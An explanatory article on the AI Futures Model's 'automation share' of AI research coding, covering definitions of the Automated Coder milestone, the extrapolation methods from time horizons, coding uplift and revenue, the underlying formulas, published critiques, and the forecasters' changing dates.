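# The share of AI research coding automated by AI in the AI Futures Model

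## What the automation share measures

The AI Futures Model is a quantitative forecast of how fast AI will improve, and especially how fast it will take over the work of improving AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in December 2025. It replaces the forecasting models behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, published that April. The model's milestones run from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that launched it, explains that a model lets forecasters weigh many considerations in the open instead of in their heads, and that nobody should trust this one completely.

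The automation share is the fraction of coding tasks in frontier AI research that AIs can do. The model includes it because AI can speed up research long before it can do all of the coding. A forecast that only extends the trend in AI coding ability to some endpoint leaves out this speedup, and accounting for it requires an estimate of how much of the work AI can do at each point along the way. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, also split AI research and development into many tasks and forecast how much more capability it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all.

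### How the parts connect

The model is a feedback loop. The capability of the best AI determines the automation share. That share, the number of human coders, and the computing power available for running AI coders together determine how much coding labor a company has. Coding labor and computing power for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run, and the researchers' judgment determines how much it learns from each. What it learns improves the software that trains AI, which makes AI more capable and raises the automation share.

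The measure of capability in this loop is effective compute, which is training compute (the computation used to train a model) multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability, effective compute quadruples. This measure requires a separate test of ability to establish when two models are equally capable. Partly for that reason, the AI Futures Model website now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The authors assume that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points to this score.

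Time horizon is a more concrete measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, an AI with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. The AI Futures Model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation will require, but it does not calculate the automation share directly from them.

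Coding uplift is how many times more coding labor a company has with AI than without it. It is usually measured as parallel uplift, which counts engineers. With a parallel uplift of 4, a company with 100 coders gets as much done as it would with 400 coders and no AI. Four hundred coders do not finish a project four times as fast as 100, because they have to divide and coordinate the work. The model therefore also uses serial uplift, the equivalent speedup of each coder, which is roughly the square root of the parallel uplift. If every engineer works ten times as fast, the parallel uplift is about 100.

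Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The model tracks it separately from coding, so at an automation share of 100%, AI can do all the coding, but people may still decide what is worth coding. The research speedup is how many times faster AI software progress runs because of AI labor. It is usually much smaller than coding uplift because extra coders soon run short of computing power for their experiments.

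### Two definitions of the Automated Coder

The share reaches 100% at a milestone called the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The milestone has two definitions.

A footnote to the December 2025 post defines an Automated Coder by comparing two versions of one company. The first keeps its human coders and gives them no AI. The second has no human coders and runs AIs on 5% of its computing power. The AI is an Automated Coder if the second company would progress as fast as the first. The comparison is set in the present day, so the standard is today's coders, however large the staff later grows.

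AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead defines AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition still compares humans alone with AIs alone, but it drops the 5% limit and the fixed date, and it is based on a company's preference rather than a comparison of speeds.

Both definitions require the AIs to work without human coders. An AI that makes human coders a hundred times as productive but leaves them one indispensable task is not an AC, because nothing would get finished if the company dismissed the coders. The milestone therefore coincides with a share of 100%. A reader commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong asked whether an AI would count if it sped up development 10 or 100 times before anyone could lay off the engineers. By this reasoning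 it would not. A commenter on AI Futures Project's August 2026 update argued that evidence that AIs work independently should weigh much more than evidence that they help people, because a speedup of any size, multiplied by zero human coders, is still zero. The objection has some force, because the August version estimates the date of AC partly from how much AI helps people.

A commenter on AI Futures Project's April update had a different complaint about the second definition, pointing out that no company actually has to choose between its engineers and its AIs. Imagining the choice doesn't help either. Near the threshold, losing either one would set the company so far back that it might go out of business, and by the time it could dismiss its engineers painlessly, it would be well past the threshold. There is a long stretch between the point where losing the engineers would be catastrophic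 and the point where the company has already dismissed them, and the commenter could not tell where in that stretch the authors meant the threshold to fall. Kokotajlo acknowledged the weaknesses, asked for a better idea, and said that the alternatives the authors had considered all seemed worse. Another commenter suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI approaches its spending on engineers' salaries. That would be far easier to observe, but it would depend on the price of AI labor as well as on what AI can do.

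The vagueness matters because the model's authors interpret the milestone differently. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median guess was that an AC needs an 80% time horizon of one year of human work, while Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributed the gap mostly to Kokotajlo thinking an AC can be less reliable and counting the tasks it must do as shorter. The difference in task length, he said, arises partly because they treat work done by many people in parallel differently. When people disagree this much about what counts as 100%, they can assign quite different shares to the same AI today.

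### Tasks, lines of code and labor

Suppose a company's coding consists of ten tasks that each take its coders a day. AI learns to do five of them almost instantly, and humans must still do the rest. All ten tasks now take five days instead of ten, so output doubles. The automation share is 50% and the coding uplift is 2.

The same arithmetic appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a rival to the AI Futures Model. If $f$ is the share of tasks that AI does, and it does them much faster than people can, then

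$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

Under Amdahl's law, if automated work takes no time, automating 90% of the work gives a speedup of 10, and automating 99% gives 100, so automating the last few tasks adds more speed than automating all the earlier ones. The AI Futures Model follows a similar basic pattern, but it lets plentiful work on automated tasks make up slightly for scarce work on the others, and it does not treat AI labor as free or instantaneous.

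The share of code that AI writes can differ greatly from the automation share. For example, AI might write 90% of a company's lines, all of them easy ones that used to take a tenth of the coders' time. Even if those lines now take no time, the coders still have nine tenths of their old work to do, so output rises by about 11%. The automation share, as the model defines it, is then nearer 10% than 90%. Because AI makes code quicker to write, people also ask for scripts and tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. These raise AI's percentage of the lines without reducing the coders' existing work. The figures that AI companies publish mostly measure the share of code AI writes.

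Labor saved is a third quantity, and it depends on what else people do with their day. METR (2026) worked through a case in which AI leads researchers to produce eight times as much code. It used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $q_n$ is the quantity of code, $q_o$ is the quantity of everything else a researcher produces, and $\beta$ is the fraction of time spent coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other work, producing eight times as much code multiplies their output by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. This assumes that more code can partly substitute for other work. If researchers needed the two in fixed proportions, coding eight times as fast would multiply their output by only 1.8.

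### What the authors measure and what they guess

The model has 33 parameters by METR's count. AI Futures Project states that only some of their values are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses".

The automation share is not among the things anyone has measured. The authors fix a curve at two places and let it supply the values in between. One is today's coding uplift, from which they work back to a share. The other is the capability level of the Automated Coder, where the share is 100%. (The August version can replace the second with the rate at which uplift is now growing.)

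METR's time horizons are actual measurements, but they have flaws. Kokotajlo notes that the people who set the human times for the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who did the shorter ones. He also notes that, because of how METR fits its curve, an AI can get a shorter horizon by improving on some tasks. Companies' revenue, which was added to the model in August, is also observed.

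Estimates of today's coding uplift combine measurement and judgment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave Kokotajlo's median estimate as 2. At the low end of the evidence was a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. At the high end was a survey of Anthropic's staff with an average of 4, which the forecasters suspect is too high. Under the simple formula above, an uplift of 1.04 corresponds to an automation share of about 4% and an uplift of 4 to a share of 75%, so most of the possible range is open before the projection starts.

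The guesses include the time horizon an AC needs and how fast companies' computing power and staff will grow. Halstead called the growth projections "somewhat rough" in August, when they had not been updated since the previous December.

### Versions of the model

The authors have published three versions:

- December 2025: the original model, which dates AC from METR's time horizons and puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did, largely because it expects less help from AI before that point.
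- April 2026: the same structure with newer METR data and faster assumed growth in time horizons, which moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.
- August 2026: coding uplift and revenue join time horizons as ways of dating AC, and the model now allows for the time it takes to train a new AI before better software has any effect.

In December, the automation share was used only to estimate how much AI speeds up research before AC, and the date of AC came from elsewhere. Since the August change, the share also helps date AC when the authors base that date on uplift. They fit the automation curve to present-day uplift and its growth, then read off the capability level at which AIs can do everything.

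*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) reported that the model had underestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters translated this into a research speedup of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The forecasters kept the model and its parameters but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Based on these and several simpler extrapolations, they now expect an AI that can replace human researchers as well as coders to arrive in 2027. They have some hypotheses about where the model went wrong but no firm conclusion yet.

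## Estimating when the share reaches 100%

No AI has reached the effective compute at which the automation share is 100%, so the AI Futures Model estimates that level by extrapolating from something observable today. The first two versions used METR's time horizon. The time horizon has no other use in the model, and Halstead has pointed out that other methods could serve the same purpose, such as older estimates based on the computation needed to match a human brain. The model's developers wanted a second method from the start but had no time to add one before the launch.

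### From dates to effective compute

The simplest forecast would extend METR's graph of time horizons by release date until the line reaches the length an Automated Coder (AC) needs. In its December 2025 post, AI Futures Project gave reasons to expect that line to bend. Companies may not be able to keep adding computing power and staff at today's rate, which would slow the trend, while AI's own help with research would speed it up. The authors therefore link time horizons to effective compute instead of to dates:

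1. They simulate AI progress with human researchers and no AI help, which gives a level of effective compute for each date.
2. They match these levels with METR's time horizons for the same dates. The trend by date becomes a trend by effective compute.
3. They extend this new trend to the time horizon they think an AC needs.
4. They read off the effective compute at that point and set the automation share there to 100%.

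They then run the full model, in which AI does speed up research, to see when effective compute gets that high.

Suppose time horizons double every four months while effective compute grows tenfold a year. Each tenfold increase then brings three doublings. If an AC requires nine more doublings, it requires a thousand times today's effective compute, which is three years away at the current pace. If AI help raises growth to a hundredfold a year, effective compute reaches that level in 18 months.

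Until August 2026, the first step treated current progress as no faster than humans would make alone. This became less accurate as AI began to help. If effective compute in the example were actually growing fifteenfold a year instead of tenfold, three doublings would require a fifteenfold increase, and a forecast based on a tenfold increase would put AC too early. The August version corrects this error.

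### What moves the date

In April 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's update asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed. Lifland answered by starting with Kokotajlo's median inputs and replacing two of them with his own, one after the other.

| Current doubling time | 80% time horizon an AC needs | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year | June 2028 |
| 4.5 months | 1 year | October 2028 |
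| 4.5 months | 125 years | December 2029 |

Lifland's own full set of median inputs gives November 2029, so these two inputs explain nearly all of the gap between their model dates.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Kokotajlo and Lifland both used 5.5 months in December, but shortened it after METR revised its measurements and new models continued to follow the fast trend. Lifland still gives a little more weight to a partial return to the slower trend.

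The required time horizon is a matter of judgment. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one in April because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also thinks an AC doesn't need to handle the longest tasks at first, as long as its time horizon grows fast enough to stay ahead of the tasks it has to do. Lifland said he did not fully understand this argument.

Raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 years adds about seven doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would add 31 months to the forecast, but in Lifland's comparison they add only 14, or about two months per doubling. The doublings speed up partly because AI is accelerating research by then, and partly because each doubling is assumed to require less additional effective compute than the one before. This second assumption, superexponential growth, is the most disputed in the original method.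 It also makes the forecast much less sensitive to a 125-fold disagreement about the required time horizon.

### The dispute over superexponential growth

The AI Futures Model's main argument is that AIs will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length. Such an AI would not start to fail at any task length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the time horizon trend must at some point become steeper than exponential.

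A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized the version of this idea in the authors' April 2025 model. In that version, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes time $T_0$, then all the doublings together take

$$T_0 + 0.9\,T_0 + 0.81\,T_0 + \dots = \frac{T_0}{0.1} = 10\,T_0$$

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, no matter how short it is at the start or how long a time horizon the milestone requires. Titotal noted that even if AIs began with a time horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would reach it before the end of 2029. The choice of 10% therefore largely determines the date, and the authors had neither justified the figure nor allowed for uncertainty about it.

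Titotal also showed that two different superexponential curves fit METR's 11 data points almost equally well, even though by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. Titotal was not convinced that longer tasks get progressively easier for AI, since there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones.

Another of titotal's objections was that the 2025 model, run backward, implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since 2022, although one of the model's own forecasters thought AI tools had added only 3% to 30%. By December, AI Futures Project had also concluded that the old model overstated, partly because of a bug, how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had also ignored diminishing returns to research. The new model's date was five years later than the old one's,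 and correcting these problems accounted for about two of those years.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. He still found some superexponential growth plausible, especially at long time horizons. He thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks was much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also thought titotal's alternative curve was less likely than his own. A longer reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, acknowledged that some of the criticisms had helped in building the new model, which lets users choose exponential or slower growth.

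The infinity argument has a gap that its proponents had noted in 2025. METR scores AIs on how often they succeed, and people also succeed less often as tasks get longer. An AI could beat humans at every length and still fail more than a fifth of the longest tasks, which would leave its 80% time horizon finite. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman AI only needs a time horizon longer than one person's lifetime of work. That threshold seems too low, because some existing software took more than a thousand person-years of work. Even if the time horizon must become infinite eventually, the upward turn might come after AC, when it would no longer affect the forecast.

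Kokotajlo tested the assumption of superexponential growth in December. With exponential growth and his other inputs unchanged, AC arrived five years later, in 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, AC arrived in 2030 even with exponential growth. He did not take the recent acceleration as strong evidence of superexponential growth, because progress on other benchmarks had also sped up. He thought it more likely that companies had expanded reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward, at a pace they could not sustain.

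Thomas Kwa of METR found an even wider range. Changing only the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets could move AC from 2028 to 2049. He concluded that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, and that even rough estimates of coding uplift would narrow the range more than time horizons do. He calculated, for example, that if AI could do at most 20% of the coding at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the share would reach 95% by the time AIs had a 14-year time horizon, probably before 2045. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters replied that there was too little evidence about uplift or how it grows to support such a calculation. The two later agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026.

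### What METR can still measure

A time horizon of a year, let alone 125 years, is far beyond what METR has measured. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for the model released two and a half months earlier was about five hours. METR's tests had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, and the human completion times for many of these were guessed rather than measured.

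At 2,000 working hours a year, getting from 12 hours to one year takes more than seven doublings, and getting to 125 years takes more than 14. The required success rate is also 80%, so the real distance is greater. Kokotajlo worried in December that METR might stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because each doubling makes the tests much more expensive to build. Nobody could then tell whether the trend was turning sharply upward.

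Whether an AI meets Kokotajlo's one-year requirement also depends on the choice of tasks, and an AI could meet it on one set and fall well short on another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AIs would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted a time horizon of hours or days.

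### Extrapolating coding uplift

Kokotajlo had written in December that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift and revenue to the model. They said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (AC), and that disagreements about superexponential growth led to vastly different dates.

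Their simple version extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI is no help at all. If $u_0$ is uplift today, $u_{AC}$ is uplift at AC and $D$ is the doubling time of uplift minus 1, the time remaining is

$$t = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives AC in May 2028.

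The full model gives an uplift of 32 at AC. The authors think this is somewhat high because the model doesn't allow for AIs doing some coding tasks less efficiently than humans. Using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. The other inputs matter more, as these calculations with the same formula show:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
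| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months partly because Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower. The uplifts of 4 and 1.04 are the high and low ends of the evidence he considered.

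Uplift has a clear advantage over time horizons. The plausible values of uplift at AC are closer together, and AI is only four or five doublings away from them, so disagreements about the shape of the trend matter less. The main weakness of using uplift is that the forecasters are much less sure how much AI helps today than METR is about how AIs perform on its tests.

In the full model, the fitted automation curve determines the uplift at AC, so that value isn't chosen in advance. Uplift minus 1 grows almost exponentially at first, and its growth speeds up as AC approaches.

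### Extrapolating revenue

For the third method, the authors relate the annualized revenue of the leading AI company to its AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, so if $R_0$ is revenue today and $\Delta$ is the number of points gained since,

$$R = R_0 \times 10^{\Delta/15}$$

They then guess how much revenue the company would have when it reaches AC. Because they relate revenue to capability instead of time, their revenue forecast also changes if data-center construction slows or AI speeds up research.

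The index was rising by about 15 points a year in August, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about that fast for several years. The authors expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth as their median for the current rate. They acknowledged that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Another weak point is the guess for revenue at AC. If that guess is ten times too high and revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, the estimated date for AC is 14 to 17 months too late.

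### Combining the three methods

The AI Futures Model is run separately with each method, and the results are combined using weights chosen by each forecaster. Uplift gets the most weight. The forecasters prefer it because they have a clearer idea of its value at AC and because it seems to grow more steadily with effective compute than time horizons do. Time horizons are easier to measure, and revenue is easy to observe but is a weaker indicator of coding ability.

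All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for AC. He said that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and that the agreement made him somewhat more confident. A fourth method, comparing real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a similar answer. Progress seemed to be about 75% as fast as in the scenario, which would put AC in mid-2027. At 60%, it would be early 2028.

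This agreement gives the dates some support, because the methods use different data and could easily have given dates a decade apart. But the methods share projections of computing power and staff, the same few people chose all the inputs, and each method includes at least one guess that could shift the date by a year or more. AI Futures Project acknowledged that the forecasters might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. The forecasters tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

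### The authors' forecasts

AI Futures Project publishes both the model's results, based on its forecasters' inputs, and the forecasters' own estimates, which they adjust for things the model leaves out. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) says that news reports had confused different kinds of estimate. Several had compared the year the forecasters once considered most likely with a later median, or had mistaken Lifland's results for Kokotajlo's. The post also distinguishes the median of many simulations from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which can be quite different. The December model dates below are medians of simulations, and the April ones use median inputs.

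| Version | Forecaster | Model's date for AC | Adjusted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | late 2029 | late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | June 2028 | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | November 2029 | mid-2030 |

AI Futures Project's April update gave Lifland's previous median as early 2032, slightly sooner than the December post did. The January clarification put his adjusted median about a year and a half after the model's date, which is consistent with mid-2032. Lifland adds this time mainly because the model may contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the 2025 model, whose date for a slightly stronger milestone was December 2028. He moved that date to 2030, and by December he thought the later date looked more accurate.

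The August revisions were small. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier to account for the comparison with *AI 2027*. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He lowered the probability it gave him for AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and for AC by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

These forecasts assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. The forecasters first stated this assumption in August. Their earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but they had given the question little thought, and some of them had been assuming none. The earlier medians are therefore not strictly comparable with the later ones.

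In November, the forecast for AI that can replace researchers as well as coders moved much further, to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. The new forecasts again assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the research speedup implied by METR's estimate was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, they had judged that actual progress was behind that scenario. The three methods had agreed on a date for AC, but all relied on the model that had not predicted this speedup.

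## Calculating the share before full automation and the speedup it brings

Between today and the Automated Coder (AC), the AI Futures Model needs an automation share for every level of effective compute. It gets these shares from a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. The share climbs slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again near the top. If $E$ is effective compute, the share is

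$$f(E) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\ln E - \ln E_m)}}$$

Here $c$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $E_m$ is the effective compute at which the share is half the ceiling, and $k$ sets the steepness.

METR's simpler model also uses a logistic curve. METR says it chose this curve because it is the simplest one that keeps a fraction between 0 and 1, and because it fits the intuition that once AI does more than half the work, each further step in capability automates a constant fraction of what is left. Neither reason is evidence that automation follows such a curve.

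### The ceiling and the two fixed points

The ceiling is 105% by default. A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so with a ceiling of 100%, humans would always do some important coding tasks better than AIs, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. With a ceiling of 105%, the curve crosses 100% at a specific level of effective compute, and the model places AC at that level.

METR calls the figure of 105% "somewhat arbitrary", but the choice considerably affects the middle of the curve. Suppose the share is 32% today and AC requires 10,000 times today's effective compute. At 100 times today's effective compute, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale, the share is 79% with a ceiling of 105%, 88% with a ceiling of 101%, and 69% with a ceiling of 120%. A ceiling close to 100% means that AIs learn most tasks early and then take a long time to learn the last few.

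In the original version, once the forecasters have chosen a ceiling, today's uplift (converted into a share) and the AC level determine the whole curve. A mistake about today's uplift changes the shares before the AC level is reached, but not the AC level itself.

When the August 2026 version uses uplift to estimate the date of AC, it sets the steepness of the curve from the current growth rate of uplift minus 1 instead of from the AC level. An error in today's uplift or its growth therefore also shifts the estimated date of AC.

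### From share to coding uplift

The model treats coding as a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. The labor that goes into task $i$ is

$$G_i = L_i + \eta_i C_i$$

where $L_i$ is human labor, $C_i$ is the computing power running AI coders on that task, and $\eta_i$ is how much labor each unit of computing power supplies. For each task, $\eta_i$ is zero until effective compute reaches the level the task requires. It then starts at a set value and keeps rising as AI improves.

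Within a task, human and AI labor are interchangeable. The economists Jones and Tonetti use the same structure to study automation in the wider economy, with capital in place of AI. In their model, capital replaces labor in a task when it becomes productive enough relative to labor.

The company divides its coders and its AI coders among the tasks in the best way it can. Total coding labor is then

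$$L = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = -2$$

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution function, and $\rho$ controls how well extra labor on one task makes up for a shortage on another. When $\rho$ is −2, extra labor makes up for only a little of the shortage. If half the tasks get unlimited labor and the others get no more than before, total coding labor rises by only 41%.

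The company can also move its coders to the tasks that AI can't do. Suppose AI does a share $f$ of the tasks at almost no cost. The automated tasks then add nothing to the integral, because a huge number raised to the power −2 is nearly zero. The human coders spread out over the remaining $1-f$, so each of those tasks gets $1/(1-f)$ times as much labor as before. This gives

$$\text{uplift} = \left[(1-f)\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{-2}\right]^{-1/2} = (1-f)^{-3/2}$$

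If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, the uplift would be $1/(1-f)$, the simple formula from METR's model. The difference is an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{1-f}$, which comes from the abundance of automated work. It means that a given uplift corresponds to a smaller share:

| Coding uplift | Share with no substitution | Share with the model's substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 4% | 3% |
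| 1.8 | 44% | 32% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 78% |
| 32 | 97% | 90% |

The same conversion also gives the share's growth rate. Kokotajlo's August medians were an uplift of 2, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months. At those values, the share is 37% and rising by about three percentage points a month.

### Why uplift is finite at 100%

As the share approaches 100%, $(1-f)^{-3/2}$ goes to infinity, but the full model gives an uplift of about 32 at AC. The full model's uplift stays finite because the company has a limited amount of computing power for AI coders, and each unit of it supplies a limited amount of labor. This limit matters most for the hardest tasks, which AIs have only just learned to do and still do least efficiently.

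The short formula already gives an uplift of 32 at a share of 90%, so it is useless for shares above that. It also overstates the uplift at lower shares, so the share behind an uplift of 1.8 is at least the 32% given in the table.

The uplift is as high as 32, even though the milestone only requires AIs to be as useful as the human coders they replace, because uplift measures AIs and humans working together, while the milestone compares AIs alone with humans alone. By then AIs are extremely productive at the tasks they learned long ago, and humans can concentrate on the tasks where AIs are still weakest, so together they can get far more done than either could alone.

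Allowing for AIs that do some tasks less efficiently than humans would lower the figure of 32. If AIs were fast enough at everything else, a company might accept their inefficiency on the last few tasks and prefer them to its coders before the uplift reached 32.

### From coding uplift to research speedup

The next step converts parallel uplift into serial uplift by raising it to a power of about 0.5, which is roughly taking its square root. A parallel uplift of 32 becomes a serial uplift of 5.7. The model uses the same exponent for people and AIs, but Thomas Kwa of METR raised the possibility that AIs might be better at dividing up work, and one of the forecasters agreed that the two should ideally have different exponents. With an exponent of 0.7, the same parallel uplift would become a serial uplift of 11.

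The model then combines coding labor with computing power into experiment throughput:

$$X = \left(\alpha\,K^{0.65\,r} + (1-\alpha)\,s^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}, \qquad r = -0.155$$

Here $K$ is computing power for experiments, $s$ is serial coding labor, and $\alpha$ is the weight on computing power. The exponent 0.65 represents diminishing returns, so ten times the computing power counts as only about 4.5 times as much. Because $r$ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other, so with $K$ fixed, even unlimited coding labor raises throughput only to a certain maximum.

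If $r$ were zero, the formula would become the Cobb-Douglas function and this maximum would disappear. METR asked Lifland why the model didn't use that simpler function, since zero is within the forecasters' plausible range for $r$. He answered, roughly, that infinite computing power would then produce infinitely fast progress even with a fixed amount of labor, which is implausible. METR thought the choice made little difference, because the ratio of labor to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period.

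Finally, the model multiplies experiment throughput by research taste to get research effort, which drives software improvements. If research taste stays the same, AI coders speed up research by the same factor as they raise throughput.

### A worked example

The numbers below illustrate the formulas and are not the model's published output. The calculation starts from an uplift of 1.8, the forecasters' median in December 2025, and holds research taste and computing power for experiments fixed. It assumes that unlimited coding labor would make research 20 times as fast, which gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.63. The first two columns treat automated work as free. The last column uses the full model's uplift of 32.

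| | Today | Halfway to AC | At AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share | 32% | 79% | 100% |
| Coding uplift | 1.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Serial uplift | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Experiment throughput | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The first column agrees with the full model, in which Lifland's December medians gave a present research speedup of 1.1. The uplift of 10 at the halfway point is probably too high. If uplift minus 1 grew exponentially all the way from 0.8 to 31, it would be 5 at the halfway point, making the uplift 6. The uplift at that point should be even lower in the full model, where more of the growth comes late. But an uplift of 6 would raise throughput by a factor of 1.4, so the correction hardly affects the speed of research.

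The assumed limit of 20 matters more. The forecasters' 90% interval for this limit, which is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labor, runs from 2 to 201 times the current speed. Across that interval, an uplift of 32 makes research between 1.2 and 2.5 times as fast. Even a company that has automated all its coding therefore gets a fairly modest speedup from coding alone. A much larger speedup requires better research taste or more computing power.

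AI Futures Project's December and August posts give dates for the milestones but don't list an automation share for each year. Kokotajlo reported that, with his December settings, serial uplift reaches about 10 in May 2030, which corresponds to a parallel uplift of about 100. By then, some months after the model's date for AC, AIs have the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company.

### Why early speedups are smaller than in the *AI 2027* model

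With Lifland's median inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* put its coding milestone in January 2027, and the December 2025 model put the same milestone in December 2031. The milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The forecasters divided the five-year delay approximately as follows:

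| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including computing power for experiments | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the first item came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs implied. The last item reflects the formula for experiment throughput. In the old model, labor was the only input to software progress, so faster coders could never run short of computing power.

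The two-year item has two causes. One is diminishing returns to research. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new one, the growth rate of software efficiency $S$ is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = R\,S^{-\beta}$$

where $R$ is research effort and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Doubling $R$ doubles the growth rate at first, but $S$ then rises faster, which makes further improvements harder and wears the gain away.

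The other cause is how the old model filled in speedups between the present and the milestone. It assumed that an AI halfway to the milestone in the logarithm of effective compute would also be halfway in the logarithm of research speedup. If the speedup were 1.1 today and 10 at the milestone, for example, it would be 3.3 at the halfway point. The new model calculates the intermediate speedups from coding labor and computing power, which gives much lower values. A bug in the old model's interpolation code accounted for about half of this difference, and the optimistic interpolation rule accounted for the other half.

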